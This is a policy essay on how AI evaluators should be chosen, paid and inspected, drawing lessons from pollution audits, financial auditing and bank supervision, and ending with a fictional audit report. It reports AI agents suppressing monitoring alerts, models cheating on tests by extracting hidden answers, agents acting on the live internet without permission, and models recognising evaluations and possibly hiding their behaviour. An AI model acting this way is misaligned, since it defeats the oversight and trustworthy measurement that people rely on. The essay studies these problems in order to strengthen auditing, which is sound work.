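The other difference is that an AI model, unlike a bond's price, may respond to being tested. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would otherwise, and one that acts as an agent may also be able to alter the evidence. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bank auditors have long had to worry that managers might falsify records. METR now recommends that AI companies protect their logs and monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because the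 AI systems being monitored might tamper with them.

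## Who should choose, pay and inspect the auditors of AI systems

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators who now work inside them. This is normal in auditing, where the company under review usually picks and pays the auditor. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company does neither.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits in each of three seasons to take measurements. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have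 cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system at about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
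2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors who came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges recheck plants under the old system, so they could compare the two.

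| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just below the legal limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Any pollutant falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors.

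Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants, but most of it was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

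The trial tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as the accuracy bonus began, and auditors at old-system plants became more accurate after a recheck, which hints that the bonus and the rechecks both mattered. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus or these rechecks in a way that isolates their effects.

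Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the state had not introduced independent rechecks at the plants by 2019. Officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The rechecks matter because a plant can still pay its assigned auditor on the side if nobody repeats the readings. The trial does not show how well Gujarat's reduced version works.

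### What carries over to a few AI companies

The main finding was that the same audit firms gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them. This probably applies to AI too, since there is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would act differently.

The rechecks are harder to copy. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had one audit a year, a 20% sample would cover about one audit, far too few to tell good evaluators from bad ones. An inspector would have to recheck part of every audit instead.

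In Gujarat, a second reading could also show who was right, because the auditors and the colleges used the same methods at the same outlet. Even careful AI evaluators can disagree about a company's safeguards, so a bonus for accuracy might reward them for guessing what the inspector thinks.

Randomly assigned AI evaluators would need longer terms than the auditors in Gujarat, who spent about three days a year at a plant, because an evaluator may need months to learn how an AI company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for financial auditors, who also need time to learn about a company. For AI, a term of perhaps three years that neither side could end early or renew would keep much of the benefit of random assignment, because the evaluator would have no future contract to protect.

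Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated American markets have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator, although they accept that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to lose. This counts against the argument, which AI companies might make, that reputation already keeps evaluators honest in such a small field.

The Gujarat plants' response also depended on penalties. A company that signs the White House accord faces no penalty if an evaluator finds a fault, though publicity may hurt it. The European Commission can fine a developer or make it withdraw a model, which is much closer to what the dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced.

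### Three reforms in financial auditing

No country's financial auditors work under anything like the full Gujarat system. American reformers have instead tried to limit the damage from letting companies choose and pay their auditors.

One reform restricts the consulting and other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. Auditors who hope to win such work have an extra reason not to upset the client. Research on credit ratings supports this concern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

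But even with a ban on consulting, auditors would still have an audit fee to protect. Gujarat's auditors filed false reports for a few hundred dollars, and KPMG tried to keep Silicon Valley Bank as an audit client. A ban also has a drawback in a field with few experts, because the people who help a company repair its safeguards may understand them best. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, which is mainly for the company's own researchers, shows how hard it can be to separate advice from assessment.

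Mandatory rotation would force companies to change audit firms every few years. Three former SEC chairmen supported it before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. The lead partner on an audit must hand over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. KPMG audited Silicon Valley Bank for almost three decades. A new firm might question judgements that the old one had stopped noticing.

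Before the trial, Gujarat already barred audit firms from staying with the same client for more than three years, and their reports were still unreliable. A firm that must move on still gains from a reputation for leniency if its next client also wants a lenient auditor. Long service can also have benefits. Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2023), in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, found that American banks set aside more money for bad loans the longer the same partner had led the audit. This may be because the partner knew the bank better. Larger allowances are more cautious but not necessarily more accurate, so this is only modest evidence against rotation.

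How a company comes to change its auditor also matters. KPMG would have had less reason to court Silicon Valley Bank's executives if the law had required it to leave instead of letting it bid against rivals.

The third reform was public inspection. The PCAOB reviews a sample of audits at the firms it oversees, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. By law, its criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

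The best argument for inspection is that auditors behave differently when they expect someone to repeat their work, as the rechecks in Gujarat suggest. But two decades of inspections did not prevent KPMG from misjudging whether Silicon Valley Bank would survive, and the PCAOB's review of bank audits appeared about 18 months after the bank failed and did not name any firm. The case shows that an inspector may find a problem too late to help the people who relied on the report, though audits might have been worse without inspection.

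### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who differ from them in several ways.

| | Resident bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | A public authority | The company |
| Power | Can demand records and order changes | Depends on an agreement with the company |
| Staff | About 65 from the OCC inside JPMorgan in 2012 | Six from METR at Anthropic, six from Apollo at OpenAI |
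| Time in place | Up to five years for some senior staff | Four months for Apollo's first review |

The staffing gap may be even wider than the table shows. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, says the biggest ones have hundreds of full-time examiners, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. It also complains of the burden, citing its survey at the end of 2023, in which boards spent 44% of their time on compliance and examiners' demands.

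Examiners seem to make banks safer. Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a set of conference slides on recent research, reports that examiners add information that public data lack, and that being on site or near the bank makes their ratings more informative. Stronger evidence comes from a group of institutions that temporarily lost much of their supervision. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, a study found that these institutions took more risk and that about 24 more of them failed as a result, costing the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

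Working inside a bank can also make examiners reluctant to challenge it. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim had unlimited access on condition that his results stayed secret. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that, after dozens of interviews, he found the New York Fed too deferential to the banks it supervised. Examiners were also afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pushed them to agree on weaker findings.

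So the problem was partly inside the New York Fed, where managers could still soften a tough examiner's report. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* describes a similar problem at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In a 2024 GAO report it cites, several FDIC examiners said managers had overridden their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate reasons.

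Supervisors usually respond by rotating staff. According to Starling Insights, the FDIC rotates its lead examiners but not the case managers who oversee large banks, while the OCC and the Federal Reserve rotate comparable managers every five years. Orrick's *CFPB limits examiner term limits to five years* (2024) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer finance law, set a five-year limit on examiner terms after its inspector general criticised the lack of a formal policy.

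Rotating examiners can weaken a friendship between an examiner and a bank, but it won't stop a cautious manager from softening the next examiner's report. Staff at organizations that evaluate AI systems therefore need a way to record disagreement, and the public needs to be told about any disagreement that the conclusion depends on.

The choice of assessor also affects the result. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that the identity of a bank's examiner partly predicted its safety rating, even among banks with similar finances. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) used this rotation to compare them and found that federal supervisors were significantly less lenient with the same banks.

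AI companies could alternate between two evaluators in the same way. Neither the company nor the evaluators would be allowed to choose the timing, and a consistent gap between the two evaluators' findings would be a reason to investigate. With so few companies, it might take years to tell a lenient evaluator from one who happened to arrive after the company had improved.

Four-month reviews make it less likely that evaluators will grow too close to a company, but they also leave little time to learn where to look for problems.

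### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out how AI companies should work with embedded evaluators. It appeared on September 18, 2026, soon after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which carry out evaluations, so they have experience of the work and an interest in the outcome.

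Each of the letter's five conditions would address a failure that occurred in finance.

| Condition | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators control their reports, have no other significant business with the company, and take no payment that depends on their findings | Banks and insurers gained from low estimates of risk by their own staff or by agencies they could choose | Excludes some of the people who know the company best |
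| Companies use several evaluators, who can publish their disagreements | OFHEO relied on a single outdated model | Takes more specialists from a small field |
| Evaluators can publish after limited redactions and speak freely to the board | Ernst & Young did not tell Lehman's directors what it had heard about Repo 105 | Disputes over secrets, and a greater risk of leaks |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation and secure funding | OFHEO's budget came under political pressure after it investigated Fannie Mae | Someone else has to guarantee the money |
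| Evaluators have the same access as senior risk staff, including private conversations | JPMorgan's reports to the OCC left out the losing portfolio's results | More outsiders see sensitive systems |

Evidence from outside finance also supports the second condition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US government's standards institute tested facial recognition software for years without measuring whether errors differed by race and sex. It began measuring this only after outside researchers published their own audit. The institute had no commercial reason to please the software's makers, but it still left out an important question.

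The first condition bans payments that depend on what the evaluator finds, but a company could still pay a fixed fee and decline to renew the contract after a bad report. KPMG's fee for auditing Silicon Valley Bank would probably meet this condition. The letter partly addresses the risk of non-renewal by calling for funding that would continue after unflattering findings, but doesn't specify who should provide it.

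### Who would pay and who would inspect

The most direct answer is a common fund, financed by a compulsory levy on every large developer based on its size. An independent body would use the money to hire qualified evaluators for fixed terms. The idea is familiar in finance, where the PCAOB gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies, although those fees pay for the inspector and not for the audits. Such a fund would have prevented insurers from switching to a more generous rating agency.

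The fund's managers would then have a lot of power. They could choose weak evaluators, or face the kind of political pressure that OFHEO did. A voluntary fund would be weaker still, since a company could stop contributing after a bad report.

Donations are the main alternative today to payment by AI companies. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs, which removes the companies' most obvious means of influencing it. But an evaluator that depends on donors has to keep them satisfied, and donors may have strong views about AI.

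Auditors may also have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has many supporters in AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to an AI safety expert who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though a METR spokesperson said the expert joined after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

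AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. They have a point, because a rule against every past connection would exclude many of the people able to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower rule, a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. This would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also exclude some qualified people.

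Brundage and colleagues also propose an inspector modeled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would address a problem that KPMG's audit exposed, which is that outsiders could not see how carefully the auditor had worked. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, as do some of the Forum's signatories.

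An inspector needs standards, and those for AI are still underdeveloped. If inspections began too early, the inspector might only check that evaluators had filled in the right forms. It could start modestly by repeating selected tests, reading the evaluators' notes and asking the company's staff whether the evaluators had spoken to the right people. It would also need to publish its findings about named evaluators, or companies choosing between them would learn little from its work.

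Legal protection for evaluators costs less. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect people who audit in good faith and follow established practices. But it is hard to decide what counts as good faith. Too broad a rule could let a careless evaluator who leaks a security flaw escape responsibility, while under too narrow a rule the threat of a lawsuit could still discourage a small non-profit from publishing.

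The company's own staff can do some of the checking. Internal auditors test a company's controls and report directly to its board, so a manager whose work they criticise should not be able to suppress the finding. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) connects internal audit to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code must decide who will assure the board that the company is managing its most serious risks properly.

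This would address a failure like Lehman's, where directors did not hear about Repo 105. A board also has to follow up on what it hears, and TD Bank's board did not do so quickly enough.

Gomez and colleagues compare the practical demands of different kinds of internal audit. Checking who can approve a release, or whether warnings reach the board, takes ordinary auditing skills and causes little delay. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. A company can hire a chief auditor and bring in outside experts for the technical work, though those experts would come from the same small group that external evaluators need.

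### How many people it would take

KPMG's audit of Silicon Valley Bank, a rough guide to scale, took 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. Audits of that size at six AI companies would need 120 people, and rechecking a fifth of the work would need another 24. At KPMG's average of roughly $270 an hour, the six audits would cost about $65 million. AI specialists would probably charge more, but large AI companies could still afford it.

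Finding the people would be harder. The METR and Apollo teams have 12 people between them. PYMNTS's *Bank Examiner Shortage Looms Amid Changing Risk Landscape* reports that a hiring freeze and resignations threaten the supply of bank examiners, so bank supervision can't spare many for AI audits.

Rapid hiring has risks even for an established supervisor. In 2009 the New York Fed was expanding its bank supervision group by about 96 posts, or 18%. The Federal Reserve's *FRB New York Operations Review Internal Team Scope Memorandum* (2009) warned that this unprecedented number of new staff significantly increased the risk of mistakes. Many of the recruits knew the industry well but needed time to learn to think like supervisors. AI evaluators who come straight from the labs may need time to learn this too.

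A compulsory levy, fixed terms and a right to speak to the board are the reforms that need the fewest people, because they mostly change whom the evaluators depend on. They could start while the field is still small. Placing several full-size teams at every company would have to wait until there are enough qualified people.

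## What an AI audit should measure, and when

OFHEO was a public regulator with no audit contract to lose, but its stress test still missed the risk at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. An independent auditor of an AI company could also examine the wrong systems at the wrong times. Auditors have to decide when to check, what the tests should contain, which activities to include, whether some limit should apply regardless of the results, and how to word their conclusions. Financial reports failed on each of these points, and every remedy has drawbacks.

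### Announced and random checks

Before a scheduled audit, an AI company could switch monitoring back on or postpone a risky experiment, much as Lehman prepared for its reporting dates. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since people tend to put things in order before an inspection.

Suppose that a company's closed test environment is in fact open to the internet on 5% of days, or about 18 days a year. An auditor who checks on n random days has this chance of finding the problem at least once:

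P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Random days checked | Chance of finding the problem | Chance if the auditor overlooks it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% |
| 59 | 95% | 78% |

An announced check may find nothing, however long it lasts, if staff close the connection beforehand. The formula assumes that the days are independent, which is roughly true if the auditor picks each day at random, even if the 18 bad days come in a row. Checking twelve consecutive days would reveal much less, because a connection that is closed on Monday will probably be closed on Tuesday too.

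Thirty visits a year to each of six companies would total 180, a lot for a small field. An auditor could instead pick past dates at random and read the network records for those days. This works only if nobody, including the AI agents under test, can alter the records.

Checking on random days is also a poor way to catch rare events. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, so checks on 12 random days in a year would have had only about an 8% chance of coinciding with it. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A training run, release or serious incident would prompt its own review, and software would continuously monitor settings that can change on any day. Their proposal reserves regular unannounced inspections for the most demanding kind of audit, which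 nobody can yet carry out, but auditors could start sampling past dates much sooner.

The averaging that the Basel Committee proposed for banks suits a quantity such as leverage. It would not help here, because a one-day gap in controls may be enough for an agent to escape.

### Hidden tests and the right to contest them

Publishing a test helps outsiders find its faults, as it did with OFHEO's, but an AI model may learn the answers during training.

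SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, had both faulty questions and leaked answers. For each problem, a model reads a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, then writes a fix. The fix must pass automatic checks that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

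| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| The checks demand a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
| The checks look for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All faulty problems | 59.4% | 82 |

In one case, the checks required a function with a particular name that the description never gave, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

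The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the set. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could have caused almost all the remaining failures. But leaked answers pushed scores up. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. A score of 80.9% could therefore be too low or too high.

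OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken, and warned that flawed evaluations can distort the case for a model's safety.

Engineers could find these faults because they could read the questions, which is a good argument for letting developers contest a test. But developers will mostly look for faults that hurt them. On a test of programming skill, a developer wants a high score, so it has good reason to report a question that wrongly fails its model. On a test of hacking ability, a low score may let it release the model with fewer safeguards, so it has little reason to report the same fault. Barr made a similar point about banks and the Federal Reserve's models. Auditors therefore need someone other than the developer to look for faults that make a model seem safer than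 it is.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Companies would still get a chance to correct factual errors, and their objections would go on record. An auditor could meet both aims by keeping the questions secret until the test is over, then showing the company the disputed ones and retiring them.

The main drawback is the constant need for new questions. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, yet dozens of faulty problems still ended up in the benchmark.

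### One model, three scores

Even with sound questions, the result depends on how evaluators mark the answers. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

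| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule for handling cheating alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 24. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, so that rule is not neutral. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far outside the range METR tested.

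METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that plans to use the model for its own software needs to know what the model can do within the rules, so cheating should count as failure. For someone worried about a break-out, finding a loophole is part of the dangerous ability, and counting it as failure would understate the risk. Auditors should choose a main rule before they see the results, but they cannot foresee every trick, so they should also publish the scores under the other rules to let readers judge how much the choice of rule matters.

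Models other than GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. The Decoder reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to break the rules of its hacking tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI has people read the records of its published tests so that cheating does not inflate the scores. It warns that more capable models may put more effort into hiding what they do.

### When a model recognises the test

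An unannounced test can surprise a company's staff, but a model may still recognise from the content that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and computer tasks and asked which came from evaluations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The researchers asked directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what models notice unprompted.

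Auditors can't reliably detect this awareness by reading a model's answers for remarks about being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test questions and ordinary ones, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness.

It is much less clear how often recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. But *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes work by Goodfire and AISI that found such awareness inflates measured safety. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier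 work in which the effects varied in size and direction. An auditor therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score.

Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to models' inner workings to deal with this problem. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument is sound.

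METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of the model's awareness of being tested beside each test result. Auditors should also give more weight to evidence that doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test, such as records of its ordinary use and the strength of the barriers around it.

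### Beyond the released model

An audit of released AI models can be accurate and still leave out training, internal use and the tests themselves, just as TD Bank's monitoring software skipped most payments.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. An auditor might approve the main product while an internal tool has much wider permissions. A model that is safe in conversation may be dangerous once it can run programs. A company may protect its public service well but leave the underlying model files easier to steal.

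The audit should also cover the evaluators' own systems. On July 28, 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. It had run the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

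Widening an audit's boundary exposes more of a company's secrets to outsiders. The more serious objection is that six people cannot examine everything, and may learn less by trying. They could start with a complete list of the company's models, training runs and test environments, then examine the riskiest and a random sample of the rest. A list also makes gaps easier to spot. JPMorgan's examiners did not notice when some regular reports stopped arriving. However, a company could leave something off the list.

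### A limit that ignores the developer's estimate

An AI equivalent of the capital floor for banks would have to work even if the developer's tests were wrong. AI risk has no agreed unit, so no rule as simple as a 3% leverage ratio is available.

An audit could measure computing power, since training a large model takes a lot of it and an auditor can count chips. Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power and checking this against what it says it did. Suppose a company's chips could supply 100 million hours of work in a quarter, and its records account for 94 million. The missing 6 million hours could have been used for a worrying training run that takes 4 million, but not for one that takes 20 million. A regulator could also cap the size of any training run that outsiders have not reviewed.

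Such a cap would be as crude as the leverage ratio, because it would treat two training runs of the same size alike even if one produced a weather model and the other a model skilled at hacking. It would also reward developers for getting more capability out of each hour of computing. Brundage and colleagues add that compute accounting is technically hard, and that auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to trust a company's figures.

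Another option is to require developers to run hacking tests only on machines physically isolated from outside networks, however unlikely they think an escape is. This would probably have prevented both the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident. An isolation rule is probably the better place to start, because an inspector can check a network connection more easily than a year of computing records. However, some tests need the internet, and a model may more easily recognise an isolated test as a test.

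### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a finding.

| Level | Time and access | Can find | Can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system, a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
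| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews, some access to models' inner workings | Careless practice, selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and the right to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
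| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several teams, unannounced inspections, records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible, AAL-2 would be possible by the middle of the year, and the top two levels might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon. They call the cost estimates very uncertain, and those for the top levels look low, given that KPMG charged $10.9 million for one audit of Silicon Valley Bank.

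Apollo's four-month review of OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2. But AAL-2 also calls for interviews with staff in several departments, and OpenAI restricts Apollo's contact with unapproved employees.

Under the proposal, each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if they changed. But AI companies change their systems constantly, and nobody has agreed how big a change should count. Readers may ignore findings that lapse every week, while loose conditions could leave outdated findings in force.

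Reports would also list what the auditors did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. METR did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and that the evaluation should not be treated as robust formal oversight. It also said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. Such statements could become standard disclaimers that protect the auditor without informing readers, unless they name the specific systems that the auditor did not examine.

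### Whether the levels could become a checklist

Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking. A company could arrange months of interviews, hand over every record on the AAL-2 list and advertise the result. The auditors might repeat its internal tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure without asking whether a test environment could reach the internet. AAL-2 explicitly acknowledges that problems may exist outside the sample, but a customer who sees only the label won't know what the sample left out.

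The label could also create a new expectation gap, because many readers would probably take "AAL-3" for a good safety grade. A level describes the auditor's confidence, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that the company's safeguards are poor.

Giving a level to each finding instead of to the whole company would reduce both problems. Auditors also need time for questions not on any list, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be free to change the scope during an audit. A second team could check whether it reaches the same conclusions from the same evidence. These changes would make companies harder to compare, and customers and insurers may prefer a single grade. But life insurers' regulators already use single grades, and they struggle to tell when a private rating is too generous.

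### One audit, reported twice

Halden AI is a fictional company with a released model called H-4. An auditor might report on it like this:

> **Independent audit of H-4**
>
> We tested H-4 from March 2 to March 20. It completed 22% of 200 hacking tasks, well below the 40% at which Halden's policy requires extra safeguards. Halden has written procedures for testing, release and incidents, and its staff completed every item on the release checklist. We visited the test environment on March 11 and found no connection to outside networks. We found no evidence that H-4 poses a serious cybersecurity risk. The assurance level is AAL-1.

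Every sentence could be true. But Halden knew the date of the visit, and its staff were already using a more capable model, H-5, inside the company. A revised report could read:

> **Independent audit of H-4, H-5 and Halden's test environment**
>
> Halden's test environment is not secure. We picked 30 days at random from the past year and read the network records, which Halden's AI agents cannot alter. On two of those days, agents under test could reach the internet. Some of them ran on H-5, an unreleased model that completed 48% of our 200 hacking tasks. Halden's policy requires extra safeguards at 40%. Halden should stop these tests until it has physically disconnected the environment. H-4, the released model, completed 22% of the tasks within the rules and another 18% by cheating. Its score is 22% if cheating counts as failure, 27% if we leave those tasks out, and 40% if cheating counts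 as success. We chose the first rule before testing, but the last may be a better guide to what H-4 could do in an attack. Halden objected to nine tasks. Outside engineers found three of them faulty, so we replaced them and repeated the test. Both models could often tell that we were testing them, so we draw no conclusion about how they behave in ordinary use. Halden's records account for 97% of its computing power. The rest is too little to train another model the size of H-5, but enough for a smaller one. We did not examine the versions of H-4 that Halden makes for individual customers, because Halden refused access, or the security of its stored models, because we ran out of time. Our finding on the test environment is at AAL-2, and our findings on the two models are at AAL-1. All of them expire on September 30, or earlier if Halden replaces either model, gives its agents new tools or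 changes the network.
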